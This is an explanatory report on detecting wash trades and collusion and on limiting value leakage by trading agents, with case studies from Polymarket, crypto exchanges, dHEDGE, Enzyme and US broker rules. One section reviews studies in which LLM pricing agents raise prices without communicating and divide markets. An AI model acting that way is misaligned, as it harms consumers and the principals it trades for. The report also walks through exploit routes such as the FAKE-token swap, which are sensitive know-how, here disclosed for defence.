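The programme helped with some cases. Panama's unit supported a tobacco-smuggling investigation that led to four arrests and the seizure of more than $10 million in cigarettes. Peru's helped disrupt a scheme to import illegally mined gold into the United States. But ICE could not say how effective the programme was overall. It counted the trade records it uploaded and the foreign officials who used its software, neither of which measures how much laundering it found. The State Department stopped funding the partner units after 2013, partly because it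 saw too little evidence that they worked.

A second audit, GAO's *Countering Illicit Finance and Trade* (2021), found that ICE analysts mostly looked up trades when an agent already had a suspect, rather than searching the data for new patterns. This avoided much of the base-rate problem, because a suspect's trade is far more likely to be illicit than a random one. But it also meant the programme rarely discovered suspects by itself.

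ICE was not sharing the data with other American agencies that might have used it, either. It said its agreements with foreign governments did not allow this. GAO recommended changing the agreements, but the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, refused. Treasury officials said in 2022 that better coordination would depend on access to this data. By February 2025, they had given no update on their own plans, according to GAO's *Countering Illicit Finance and Trade* recommendations page.

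ICE has since improved how it manages the programme. In 2022, it produced a strategy through 2027, and by fiscal year 2024 it had set baselines for some performance measures. GAO now considers both of its 2020 recommendations fulfilled. This shows that ICE has a plan and a way to track its progress, but not that matching records has started to catch more launderers.

Governments are still adding guidance and rules. Britain added a section on customs data to its *Trade-Based Money Laundering (TBML) handbook* (2025). In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 called for stricter requirements for importers and higher penalties, according to International Trade Insights (2026). Stricter enforcement could produce more confirmed cases, which researchers need to measure how many of a test's flags are right.

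## Detecting wash trades and collusive counterparties

A price test compares one trade with others, so it depends on those other trades being real. Anyone with two accounts can fake a trade by selling a coin from one account to the other, and the exchange records the price and quantity as it would for a sale between strangers. Investigators who suspect this have to examine the accounts as well as the prices.

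### Wash trades, prearranged trades and tacit collusion

In a wash trade, the same owner is on both sides. A trader with 1,000 coins worth $1 each might sell them for $10 each to another account they own. The trader still has the same coins and the same cash, apart from about $20 in fees if the exchange charges each side 0.1%. But the public record shows a $10,000 sale at $10 a coin. The Commodity Exchange Act has banned the practice in the United States since 1936.

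In a prearranged trade, two different owners agree on a deal and then put it through the market. If a principal's agent buys those 1,000 coins from an accomplice at $10 each, the public record looks the same as before, but $9,000 has moved from the principal to the accomplice. The same arrangement would transfer no net value at $1 each, because that is what the coins are worth.

Hijacked accounts blur this distinction, because one person controls both sides of a trade without owning both. In the Wilson Learning case, the matched trades between L&H and the nine hijacked accounts would look like wash trades to anyone who traced the orders to their source. They still moved money, because the accounts' real owners bore the losses.

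Tacit collusion needs no arrangement. Suppose two suppliers sell a part that costs each of them $10 to supply, and competition would push the price down to about that. Each charges $13 because it expects the other to match any cut. A company that buys 1,000 parts a month overpays by about $3,000 a month, even though the suppliers have never spoken. A test that compares their quotes would find nothing wrong, since both are $13.

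### How fake trades corrupt the reference price

Suppose a monitor uses the day's average price, weighted by quantity, as its reference price and rejects any purchase more than 10% above it. Strangers make ten trades of 100 coins each at $1. A colluder then passes another 100 coins back and forth between two accounts 90 times at $10. The average becomes

(1,000 × $1 + 9,000 × $10) / 10,000 = $9.10.

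If the agent now buys 1,000 coins from the colluder at $10 each, the monitor accepts the price because it is only 9.9% above the average. The principal loses $9,000. The fake trades cost the colluder $180 in fees and required only 100 coins and $1,000 in cash, which the colluder reused in each trade.

More robust averages don't help once the fake trades outnumber the real ones. The median price here is $10. A filter like DIA's, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of trades, would discard all ten real trades and give a reference price of $10.

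The colluder's main obstacle is other traders, because a buy order goes to the cheapest seller first. A wash trader on an order book therefore has to trade at a price between the bid and the ask. That gap may be only a cent in a busy market, but it can be wide in a thin one, and the colluder can widen it further by buying up the few cheap offers.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Polymarket, a crypto-based exchange where people bet on events by trading shares that pay $1 if a prediction comes true. In a market on an American football award, an account called zhongxin traded with accounts linked to it by money transfers. In one round of trades, the recorded price rose from 94.9 cents to 98.4 cents in just over a minute. In another round about ten minutes later, it fell from 98.4 cents to 94.4 cents. Nobody else traded during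 either round.

Fake volume also makes a thin market look deep. If three quarters of the reported volume is fake, the square-root law implies that an order will move the price twice as far as a trader expects.

### Clues that accounts belong together

The most direct sign of wash trading is an account that trades with itself. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) found 5,501 accounts that did this on EtherDelta, an exchange on Ethereum. An exchange can easily block such trades, as Polymarket has done since April 2023. A careful wash trader therefore uses several accounts, and investigators have to connect them.

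On a public blockchain, investigators can often identify colluding accounts by tracing their funding. Sirolly and colleagues traced the funding of 1,028 Polymarket accounts back to one called fengchu, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The accounts traded $407 million worth of shares, almost all in sports markets, and together lost only $511. Account creation times can also help. Another suspicious account traded with 1,811 others, all created within 18 minutes of each other.

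Shared funding is a reason to investigate two accounts, but it doesn't prove collusion, because two strangers who withdraw coins from the same exchange may both appear to have received money from one address. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pumpfun Meme Coins* (2026) maps funding links between traders and cautions that neither a common source of money nor heavy trading is enough to identify wash trading.

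Matching trade sizes and times are stronger evidence of coordination. Two Polymarket accounts with names beginning "MAY" passed the same 7,291.07 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, while everyone else made two trades in that market. Two strangers might trade such an odd quantity once, but they are very unlikely to do it 90 times.

Investigators also check whether each account ends up holding what it held at the start. A wash trader wants volume rather than a bigger stake, so the positions tend to return to zero. But many honest day traders also finish the day with no open positions, so this clue is weak by itself.

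An account's counterparties can also reveal collusion. People on an exchange usually can't see who they are trading with, so an active trader should have many different counterparties. On EtherDelta and a similar exchange, IDEX, Victor and Weintraud found that the median account made one trade per partner, and the 99th percentile was 3.25. A group of accounts that trade hundreds of times with each other and rarely with anyone else is very unlikely to have formed by chance.

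### Four accounts as a graph

Investigators look for such groups by drawing a graph with a dot for each account and an arrow from seller to buyer for each trade. Suppose one person owns accounts A, B and C, and a stranger owns D. The table shows how each account's coin balance changes.

| Trade | A | B | C | D |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| A sells 100 coins to B | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| B sells 100 coins to C | 0 | −100 | +100 | 0 |
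| C sells 100 coins to A | +100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| A sells 10 coins to D | −10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Net change | −10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

The first three arrows form a loop that leaves every account's balance unchanged. The exchange reports a volume of 310 coins, but only 10 coins have a new owner.

Victor and Weintraud search for loops like this. Their program finds groups in which a path of arrows leads from every account to every other. A, B and C form such a group, but D isn't in it because no arrow leads out of D. The program keeps groups that recur at least 100 times, then looks for a set of trades within an hour, a day or a week that returns every account to its starting position, give or take 1% of the average trade size.

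A stranger can break the loop by accident. If D buys the 100 coins from C before A can, the arrows run from A to B to C to D without returning to A, so the program finds no loop.

The method of Sirolly and colleagues doesn't need a loop. Each account gets a starting score, which is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. A, B and C start at 1, and D, who kept the coins, starts at 0. The program then repeatedly updates each score:

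new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of its counterparties),

where the average gives more weight to the counterparties an account trades with most. A did 200 of its 210 coins' worth of trading with B and C, so its first new score is ½ × (1 + 200/210), or about 0.98. D traded only with A and gets ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5. After more rounds the scores settle at 0.986 for A, 0.995 for B and C, and 0.493 for D.

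The program flags a trade if both accounts score at or above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, at the point where the flagged accounts trade least with everyone else. Here the cutoff is 0.986, so the program flags the three wash trades but not D's purchase. The scores cover an account's trades in every market, so one interrupted loop hardly changes the score of an account with a long history.

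Neither method is designed to find a theft. After a thief sells a principal overpriced coins, the principal holds the coins and the thief holds the cash, so nobody's position has returned to zero. To catch this, an exchange could add up the value leak separately for each counterparty. Suppose an agent buys $1,000 worth of coins from each of 190 strangers and overpays by 0.1%, which costs the principal $190 in total. It also makes ten $1,000 purchases from a single account and overpays by 8%, which costs $800. The single account stands out even if each purchase was within the permitted range.

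### Fake volume on crypto exchanges

Many large crypto exchanges don't publish which accounts made each trade, so outsiders can't draw a graph of who traded with whom. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) instead used trade sizes to look for wash trading, with data from 29 exchanges between July and November 2019.

One study looked for wash trading by testing whether trade sizes on crypto exchanges followed three patterns. The first is Benford's law, which holds that in many kinds of natural data, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The second is people's preference for round amounts, and the third is that very large trades usually become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases. The regulated exchanges passed every test, while the less popular unregulated exchanges failed more than 60% of them.

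The researchers estimated fake volume from rounding, because programs that generate fake trades tend to produce unrounded amounts. On regulated exchanges, round trades made up about 30% of the total. Suppose an unregulated exchange reports $30 million in round trades and $270 million in others. At the regulated exchanges' ratio, $30 million in round trades would come with $70 million in others, so the remaining $200 million counts as fake. The actual estimate used a regression based on the same idea. By this measure, an average of 77.5% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fake, or about 61% after adjusting for differences such as the exchanges' age and web traffic.

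To check the method, Cong and colleagues used two of the three regulated exchanges to estimate the fake volume on the third. The estimates averaged less than 5%. This shows that the regulated exchanges resemble each other, but it doesn't test the main assumption, that honest customers round their trades equally often on every exchange. If unregulated exchanges attract more people who trade through software, the method counts some of their honest trades as fake. The other two tests make it harder to dismiss the whole result this way, since honest software has no obvious reason to violate Benford's law.

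The exchanges had a motive to fake trades because people often look at rankings by volume when choosing where to trade. The researchers estimated that faking 70% of its volume moved an exchange up 46 places. They also found that wash trading was associated with higher prices on the same exchange in the short term. Fake trades might raise prices, but wash trading also tended to follow price rises.

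Victor and Weintraud found at least $159 million in wash trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, where the accounts are public. These made up about 4% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. For about a tenth of EtherDelta's tokens, almost all trading was wash trading. The fees on these wash trades totaled only $478,000.

The researchers had no list of confirmed wash trades to check their results against. But self-trades need no confirmation, and they accounted for $65 million of the $76 million in wash trading detected on EtherDelta. For the rest, the researchers chose strict settings and called the total a lower bound. They also found that trade sizes on the two exchanges looked natural, so a test based on sizes might have missed the wash trading entirely.

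Leaked records from Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange that has since collapsed, provide firmer evidence. They show that the same account was both buyer and seller in 1.4% of the exchange's trading volume from 2011 to 2013.

### Estimates for Polymarket

Sirolly and colleagues applied their method to all 67.7 million trades in Polymarket's order books from November 2022 to October 2025. They flagged about 24% of all shares traded as likely wash trades. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in October 2025. Traders may have been hoping for free tokens, which crypto companies often give to their most active users.

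The 24% is measured in shares, and some shares cost a tenth of a cent. One group of about 43,000 accounts traded 188 million shares worth about $1 million. The fake percentage of dollar volume could therefore be quite different.

The researchers had no confirmed labels either, so they checked their results against groups of accounts they had linked in other ways, such as by money transfers or similar names. Their method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the fengchu group. On Polymarket, it also flagged 80.5% of the volume that Victor and Weintraud's method flagged, while Victor and Weintraud's method flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the researchers' method did.

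These comparisons show that the method finds many wash trades, but not how many honest trades it flags by mistake. The researchers also chose some of its settings by checking that it flagged obviously strange groups, so its success with such groups is partly a result of that choice. The method flagged almost nothing before June 2024, which is better evidence against widespread false alarms. If it often flagged ordinary trading by mistake, it should have done so in earlier years too.

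Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, judged that about a third of the trading in Polymarket's US presidential market was likely wash trading (Fortune, 2024). Sirolly and colleagues flagged none in that market because no cutoff separated a closed group cleanly enough from everyone else. Their rule is strict, so this result doesn't show that the market was clean.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a simpler rule that doesn't examine groups of accounts, and flagged a median of 0.97% of trading across 600 markets. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied Sirolly and colleagues' method to a smaller set of markets and flagged 13.8% of shares. It removed those trades before using prices as forecasts, because wash trades can move a price without adding information.

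*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how concentrated each buyer's trading was among counterparties. The measure sums the squares of each counterparty's share of an account's trading, so an account with one partner scores 1 and an account with two equal partners scores 0.5. The 17.7% of accounts that scored at least 0.5 spent only 3.9% of the money. Many of them may belong to beginners, because someone who has bought once from one seller also scores 1.

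| Source | What it counted | Result |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Sirolly and colleagues | Closed groups, all markets | 24% of shares |
| Chaos Labs | Suspicious high-volume traders, presidential market | About a third of volume |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | Simple patterns, 600 markets | Median of 0.97% |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Closed groups, selected markets | 13.8% of shares |
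| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | Buyers with few counterparties | 3.9% of money spent |

The figures cover different markets and periods, so they don't all contradict each other. But anyone who quotes one should say what the researchers counted.

### Honest traders who look suspicious

A market maker is a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell, and earns a little on the difference in price. Like wash traders, market makers trade all day, often in equal amounts, and try to finish with no position.

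The scoring method handles the simplest case well. If a market maker always closes its positions, but all its customers keep what they buy and trade with nobody else, the market maker's score settles at about 0.67, well below the lowest possible cutoff of 0.8. But if two honest market makers trade almost entirely with each other, both will score close to 1. This could easily happen in a market with few other traders. Sirolly and colleagues reduce the risk by combining an account's trades across all its markets.

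A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify wash trades. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades on the exchange Kalshi in perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Nearly half of the trades had the same dollar size, and these made up 63% of the total value. After people on X accused Kalshi of exaggerating its volume, Kalshi (2026) replied that the trades in question were between one market maker and hundreds of separate customers. The customers usually profited at the market maker's expense. According to Kalshi, it pays market makers a flat fee to keep offers open at all times, so they sometimes have to accept bad trades.

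If Kalshi's description is right, these were not wash trades, because money moved between different owners. The losses alone don't rule out collusion, though, since a market maker that steadily loses to a few chosen customers might be passing them money by arrangement. Collusion is much less likely with hundreds of unrelated customers. Kalshi checks its customers' identities, so it is well placed to know whether they are unrelated, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer.

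### Cheap accounts and missing records

Opening an account on a blockchain costs almost nothing and requires no identification. The largest group that Sirolly and colleagues found had 109,142 accounts. In another group, 81 accounts traded at a time, each usually for less than a day. A new account then replaced each one, receiving its money through intermediary accounts that never traded. The researchers' method flagged only 56% of the trading within this second group. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a counterparty is honest, which is one reason to prefer an allowlist of known counterparties.

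Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. IDEX introduced them in July 2019, and wash trading there was lower afterwards, although it had been falling since the start of that year.

Wash traders can also adapt to a published method. One Polymarket account bought about 15,000 shares and repeatedly sold and bought back 12,000 of them, always keeping at least 3,000. It closed its position only at the end, selling everything to other traders over nine days. The method flagged none of its group's trades.

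No single investigator can get all the evidence. If a wash trader sends money between accounts through a large exchange such as Binance, outsiders can no longer trace it. Two colluders can also split a deal between exchanges. Suppose an agent buys a contract from an accomplice at $105 on one exchange and sells it back at $100 on another. Each exchange sees one ordinary trade, and only someone with both records can see the $5 loss. The principal has both records, but may not know that the same person was on the other side each time.

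### AI agents that keep prices high

None of these methods would detect tacit collusion, because the sellers don't trade with each other or share money. Investigators would have to show that prices are higher than competition would allow, and then rule out innocent explanations for the high prices.

The two suppliers in the earlier example show why high prices can last without an agreement. At $13, each sells 500 parts a month and makes a $1,500 profit. If one cuts its price to $12.90, it sells all 1,000 parts and makes $2,900 that month. But if the other then drops to $10, neither makes a profit afterwards. A supplier that cares about the next few months will therefore keep its price at $13. With five suppliers, each sells only 200 parts and makes $600 a month, so one month of undercutting earns almost as much as five months of cooperation, and the high price is harder to maintain.

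*Institutional AI* (2026) reviews earlier research in which economists showed that simple, separate learning programs sometimes settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error that estimates how much profit each choice will bring.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI models would do the same. In their main experiment, as described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two firms each had a GPT-4 agent set prices. In each period, each agent chose a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers compared prices in the last 50 periods with the competitive price and with the price a single owner of both firms would charge.

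The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Prices were higher when their instructions stressed not undermining profitability than when the instructions pointed out that a firm sells more by undercutting its competitor. A company could therefore encourage collusion with an instruction that sounds like ordinary business advice.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion depends heavily on the market. Agents instructed to value future profits kept prices high, while agents that valued only present profits competed. Collusion was strong among three patient agents but weak among five, as the incentive to undercut would suggest. When AI models faced Q-learning programs, prices stayed close to the competitive level for all 1,000 periods, apparently because the programs couldn't interpret the models' attempts to cooperate.

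These results are a good reason not to assume real markets will behave like the original experiment. It had two sellers that used the same model and saw each other's prices immediately, and no new competitor could enter. The researchers also picked GPT-4 because it was good at finding the most profitable price when it had no competitor. But some online markets do have few sellers and public prices, and many firms may end up using the same few models.

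AI agents can also collude without setting prices. *Institutional AI* describes experiments in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. The firms had a lasting memory and could not talk to each other, but they still divided the market by specialising in different products. A buyer who asked for competing quotes might then find only one serious seller for each product.

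The same paper cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which the buyers were also AI agents. An online platform and its sellers each learned to exploit biases in how these agents chose products. Their strategies reinforced each other and left consumers worse off, even though the platform and the sellers had no agreement with each other.

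## Limits on trades and how much can still leak

A principal can stop some bad trades by setting limits that the trading system checks before it accepts an order. An allowlist names the only assets, markets or counterparties an agent may use. A price band rejects any trade priced too far from the reference price, and a loss budget caps the total value that trades may lose over a period.

| Limit | What it checks | The most that can leak | Honest trading it blocks |
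| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Separate account | The money within the agent's reach | The whole balance, plus top-ups and loans | Trades larger than the balance |
| Size or rate cap | The value of one order, or of all orders in a period | The full cap, for every order or period | Large or urgent trades |
| Asset allowlist | What the agent trades | Whatever the listed markets allow | New assets |
| Counterparty allowlist | Who is on the other side | Everything, if a listed party colludes | Better offers from strangers |
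| Price band | The price of each trade | The tolerated share of every trade | Trades in thin or fast markets |
| Loss budget | The total loss over a period | The budget, then every refill | Trading after an unlucky run |
| Hold on proceeds | When a counterparty may take money out | Everything, if the hold ends too soon | Quick payment of honest sellers |

### Separate accounts and caps

A separate account is the simplest limit, and it needs no reference price. If a principal with $1 million gives an agent an account with $10,000 in it, the agent's trades can lose at most $10,000, as long as nothing refills the account. If a program tops it up to $10,000 every night, a thief who starts on Monday could take $50,000 by Friday.

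It also assumes that the agent can't borrow. The Japanese investor whose hijacked account bought shares on margin could lose more than the cash in the account. The trading platform Pacifica lets the creator of a shared account cap borrowing for each asset. According to Pacifica's *Risk Controls*, the cap applies to every order, including those a program places.

A cap on the size of each order does little by itself, because an agent with a $1,000 limit can place ten orders. A rate cap instead limits the total spent in each period. Consensys Diligence's *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (2025) is an audit of software that lets a crypto wallet's owner delegate transfers up to a set amount per period and tracks how much the delegate has spent. If a rate cap resets at a fixed time, an agent can spend one full allowance just before the reset and another just after, so it can spend up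 to twice the cap within a few minutes.

A principal can also cap each market separately. The crypto service Lido limits each sub-account as well as the total. *Roles & Capabilities*, from the crypto lending service Morpho, recommends restrictive caps on each market to contain the damage that someone who allocates depositors' money could do. The person in charge of Morpho's caps can lower one immediately but has to wait before raising one. The delay is sensible because it prevents a thief who took over that role from opening a new market at once.

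Rate caps hurt honest agents most in an emergency. An agent that holds $100,000 worth of a falling coin and may sell only $20,000 worth a day needs five days to sell it all.

### Allowlists

An asset allowlist can keep an agent out of thinly traded markets, where a colluder can set the price. The Binance attackers could not have used Viacoin if their victims' accounts could only buy bitcoin and ether. But the same list would also stop an honest agent from buying promising new coins, and a coin that trades heavily when the principal lists it may trade much less a year later.

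Someone other than the agent needs to control the list. On Pacifica, the creator of a shared account can change its lists at any time without notifying depositors. A dishonest creator could add a worthless asset and buy it the same day.

Companies commonly require employees to buy from approved suppliers, which is a form of counterparty allowlist. The allowlist stops an employee from ordering parts from a friend's newly formed company, but an approved supplier can still overcharge and pay the employee a kickback, or send an empty box.

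### Why a price band alone fails

Price bands are good at stopping absurd trades. A 10% band would have blocked both the $50 million swap through Aave's website and the purchase of $1 coins at $10 each. But a band applies to each trade separately, so an agent can lose the permitted amount repeatedly.

If every trade loses a share s of the money, and the agent trades the whole balance each time, the share left after n trades is

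(1 − s)^n.

| Loss allowed per trade | Left after 10 trades | Left after 30 trades | Left after 100 trades |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | Almost nothing |

With a 3% band, an agent that trades its whole balance and loses the full 3% each time will lose half the money in 23 trades, which a program might make in a minute. Smaller trades only slow the loss. If each trade uses a tenth of the balance, losing half takes about ten times as many trades.

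If the principal set the tolerance s to zero, the band would block nearly all honest trades, because fees and price impact make most of them slightly worse than the reference price.

### The dHEDGE disclosure

dHEDGE makes software for crypto funds. Investors put money into a shared pool, and a manager trades with it on approved services. dHEDGE's *Managers* promises that a manager never has permission to withdraw investors' capital, much as sellers of trading software promise that they can't withdraw from a customer's account.

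In February 2023, a research group called Quantish found that a manager could take almost all of the money anyway. dHEDGE checked that each swap began and ended with approved tokens, that the proceeds came back to the pool and that the swap lost less than 10%. It did not check the tokens in between. Quantish's *dHEDGE manager can steal almost all the clients' funds* (2023) describes the attack:

1. The manager creates a worthless token called FAKE.
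2. The manager sets up one market that exchanges USDT for FAKE and another that exchanges FAKE for USDC. USDT and USDC are both approved and each worth about a dollar. The manager supplies the two markets so that 100 USDT going in becomes 90 USDC coming out.
3. The manager has the investors' pool swap its money through both markets. The swap passes every check, and the missing 10% stays in the manager's markets.
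4. The manager repeats the swap many times, then empties the two markets.

About 35% of the investors' money is left after 10 swaps (0.9^10), and about 4% after 30. Quantish gives 35% as the share stolen after 10 swaps, but the manager would have stolen about 65%. Its figure of 96% stolen after 30 swaps is correct. Some pools held more than $15 million, so a manager could have taken about $14.4 million in 30 swaps. All the swaps could go into one blockchain transaction, leaving investors no time to react.

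The attack depends on both the tolerance and the unchecked token. The tolerance lets each swap lose up to 10%, and the manager can capture that loss because nobody else trades FAKE. USDT and USDC trade heavily against each other, so a manager who had to swap them directly would have struggled to get a price 10% too low, and other traders would have competed for the difference.

Quantish suggested comparing each route with a direct swap and rejecting the route if the direct swap was 10% better. This would have caught the 90 USDC route, but a route that was 9% worse would still have passed, and thirty such swaps would take about 94% of the money. Quantish's stronger suggestion was to add up a pool's losses over the last few transactions and pause the pool if they looked like theft.

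dHEDGE replied that it already knew of the problem and that the nature of such funds made a fix impossible. It closed the report as "won't fix", said it would add a risk disclaimer and paid Quantish $500 as a goodwill gesture. dHEDGE was right that managers who can trade freely will always be able to leak some value. But that is no argument against limiting the total, which would have turned a loss of 96% in one transaction into a much smaller one.

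dHEDGE now warns investors more openly. It offers rewards for bug reports through a platform called Immunefi, and Immunefi's *dHEDGE* (2021), updated in September 2026, excludes managers' attacks that relate to "poor trading practices or slippage". It also warns that a manager's poor risk management could cause a complete loss. Terms that Immunefi dated February 2026 still described managers as generally not trusted. dHEDGE therefore rewards people who find other ways for a manager to steal, but treats theft through bad prices as a risk that investors accept.

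### Where the reference price comes from

A price band provides even less protection if a thief can move the reference price. DRLVaultV3 was a program that held a pool of crypto and switched it between USDC and WETH, a token worth the same as ether. Its slippage limit was a strict 0.5%, but it calculated that limit from the current price in the market where it was about to trade.

On November 10, 2025, an attacker borrowed about 14 million USDC and bought so much WETH that its price in that market jumped. The attacker then triggered the program's own function for buying WETH, which bought at the raised price. The attacker sold the WETH from the first purchase at a profit. Verichains' *The DRLVaultV3 Exploit* reports that the attacker's address was labeled "white hat", a term for hackers who return what they take. Verichains expected the money to be returned.

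Suppose ether is worth $3,000 and an attacker pushes the market price to $3,300. A program that spends $99,000 should receive 33 ether, but at the manipulated price it would get 30. If the program tolerates receiving 0.5% less than that, it accepts as little as 29.85 ether, which is worth $89,550. At that minimum it loses about 9.5%, but its records show a loss of 0.5%.

Verichains recommends calculating the lowest acceptable amount outside the blockchain and sending it with the order, or using a trusted price service or a time-averaged price. Sending the amount with the order protects an honest trader from outsiders, but an agent that wants to lose money can send a minimum of zero. The principal therefore has to set the minimum or choose its source.

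*ERC-8377* (Firdani, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this on Ethereum. At each swap, the software gets a fresh price from a source independent of the market in use, then subtracts the normal cost of trading, then the tolerance. If the reference price implies 1,000 tokens, the normal cost is 0.3% and the tolerance is 0.5%, the buyer must receive at least 992. The software also measures how many tokens arrive in the buyer's account, because a malicious route could report tokens it never delivered.

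In Firdani's draft, whoever requests the swap also chooses the price source and the tolerance. A principal would need to fix both before using the draft's design to restrain an agent. Firdani acknowledges that someone can still extract value within the tolerance.

A principal can occasionally avoid even that by demanding a profit on every trade. OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a system that buys tokens only at a set discount to an outside price and redeems them for cash later. As long as the outside price is right, the system always receives tokens worth at least what it pays. Presumably sellers accept the discount because they want cash immediately. An agent that has to buy ordinary goods or shares will rarely find sellers willing to accept such a discount.

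### What US brokers must check

American stockbrokers have to use several of these limits together. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, one of its main reasons was the damage from erroneous orders. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires them to block:

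- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders outside reasonable limits on price or size, whether individually or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders for securities that the customer isn't allowed to trade.

Brokers set their own limits, and some have set them badly. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a case the SEC settled with a firm that had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". The SEC alleged that the firm disrupted markets on at least fifteen occasions from late 2012 to mid-2014.

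Even ordinary limits can be loose for cheap assets. Matrix Executions' *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2022) lists one broker's settings for options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. For an option trading at $5 or less, the broker rejects a limit price 50 cents or more beyond the market. If sellers are asking 10 cents, an order to pay up to 59 cents passes, and in a thin market a colluder could be waiting to sell at that price, nearly six times the asking price. For a $50 option, the broker allows less than $1, so a buyer could overpay by at most about 2%.

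Price checks also work badly when the reference price moves with the agent's own orders. In the Wilson Learning case, the share price rose from ¥84 to ¥110. If a broker had allowed each order to be up to 5% above the last trade, the price could have reached ¥110 in six steps with every order passing. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, describes a better method in its *Market Access Rule*. A firm that splits a large order into smaller ones can compare them all with the price at the start. With ¥84 as the fixed reference price, the same 5% limit would have stopped the buying at about ¥88.

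FINRA also advises firms to consider how heavily a security trades and how quickly new offers arrive. Montagnino, of the software company Eventus, discusses a disciplinary case in which a firm's price checks failed outside normal trading hours, when few people were trading. Users of the firm's system had also overridden some warnings, and the firm had not recorded why.

The rule exists mainly to protect brokers and markets from mistakes. The SEC describes the rule's financial checks as a way to limit the broker's exposure. A thief who spends a customer's own $10,000 on overpriced shares might never approach a credit limit, so the broker could comply fully while the thief empties the account.

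The broker must keep the financial checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them. This requirement is useful for any principal, including an agent, because a strict limit doesn't constrain a principal that can change it. FINRA has criticised firms for raising limits during the day without approval and for failing to restore them afterwards.

### Enzyme's loss budget

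A loss budget addresses the main weakness of a price band by adding up losses across trades. In Enzyme's fund software, each fund chooses a tolerance, such as 10%. Slippage from each trade adds to a running total, and the software rejects any trade that would push the total above the tolerance. The total then falls at a constant rate that restores the full tolerance in seven days.

Suppose a dishonest manager loses 10% of a $1 million fund on Monday morning, leaving $900,000. The manager can't immediately lose any more. By Thursday evening, half the tolerance is available again, enough to lose another 5%, or $45,000. If the manager instead waits until the following Monday, the full 10% is available, or $90,000. Losing that would leave $810,000, a total loss of 19% in a week.

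In general, a manager who uses the full tolerance T at the start and after every weekly refill leaves

(1 − T)^(w + 1)

of the fund after w weeks. With a 10% tolerance, about 69% is gone after ten weeks. With a 5% tolerance, about 43% is gone.

The *enzyme.policy* documentation for the Web3-Ethereum-Defi programming library says that a fund with this budget "can bleed only 10% a week". That is accurate for later weeks, but the first seven days can include both the original tolerance and a full refill. A lower percentage limit can also allow larger losses if it covers a shorter period. In an example from Enzyme, a fund limits its losses to 5% over 24 hours. If that tolerance refills in the same way, a manager could take about 34% in a week.

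Enzyme considered it extremely difficult to prevent theft completely without restricting managers too much, so it aimed instead to slow theft down enough for investors to notice and leave. It described the same trick as the dHEDGE disclosure, in which the manager routes a swap through a market they own. With a budget of 10%, the manager's first burst of swaps would take 10% of the fund, compared with 96% at dHEDGE.

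The plan depends on investors checking the fund often. They may also find it difficult to leave, because a manager can move the fund's money into what Enzyme calls external positions, such as loans on other crypto services, and departing investors can't force the fund to bring it back. Enzyme lets funds prohibit such positions.

The budget also excludes slippage on trading services that Enzyme's governing council has listed because it believes managers can't use them to steal. If the council is wrong about one of them, the budget sets no limit on losses through it. The budget doesn't cover external positions either. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Sulu Extensions XV Smart Contracts* (2024) describes one type of external position that would have let a manager steal investors' money by putting it into a malicious token. Enzyme corrected the fault.

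ChainSecurity also reviewed a broader version of the budget, which tracks losses in the value of the fund's shares over a rolling period and blocks the manager's actions once those losses exceed the tolerance. A designated person can also shut off the manager's access completely. Otherwise, a thief could keep stealing as the budget refills.

Enzyme has since become much more cautious in its promises. Its *User Roles*, written for an earlier version of the software, called fund owners "untrusted by default". Its *Asset Management* later said the loss budget limited both accidental losses and deliberate attempts to drain a fund. But according to its *End users*, Enzyme has treated managers as fully trusted since November 1, 2026. Its *Operations Control* describes the budget as a guard against mistakes, "not protection against a malicious or compromised Asset Manager".

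The budget works as before, so it should still slow down a thief who trades through the services it covers. But investors would be unwise to rely on it alone. Enzyme now tells fund owners to appoint only managers they would trust as much as themselves, which defeats much of the purpose of a limited permission.

### Holds and cancelled trades

A hold on proceeds gives the principal time to complain about a bad trade before the counterparty can withdraw the money, as Binance's freeze on withdrawals did in 2018, but it doesn't prevent the trade.

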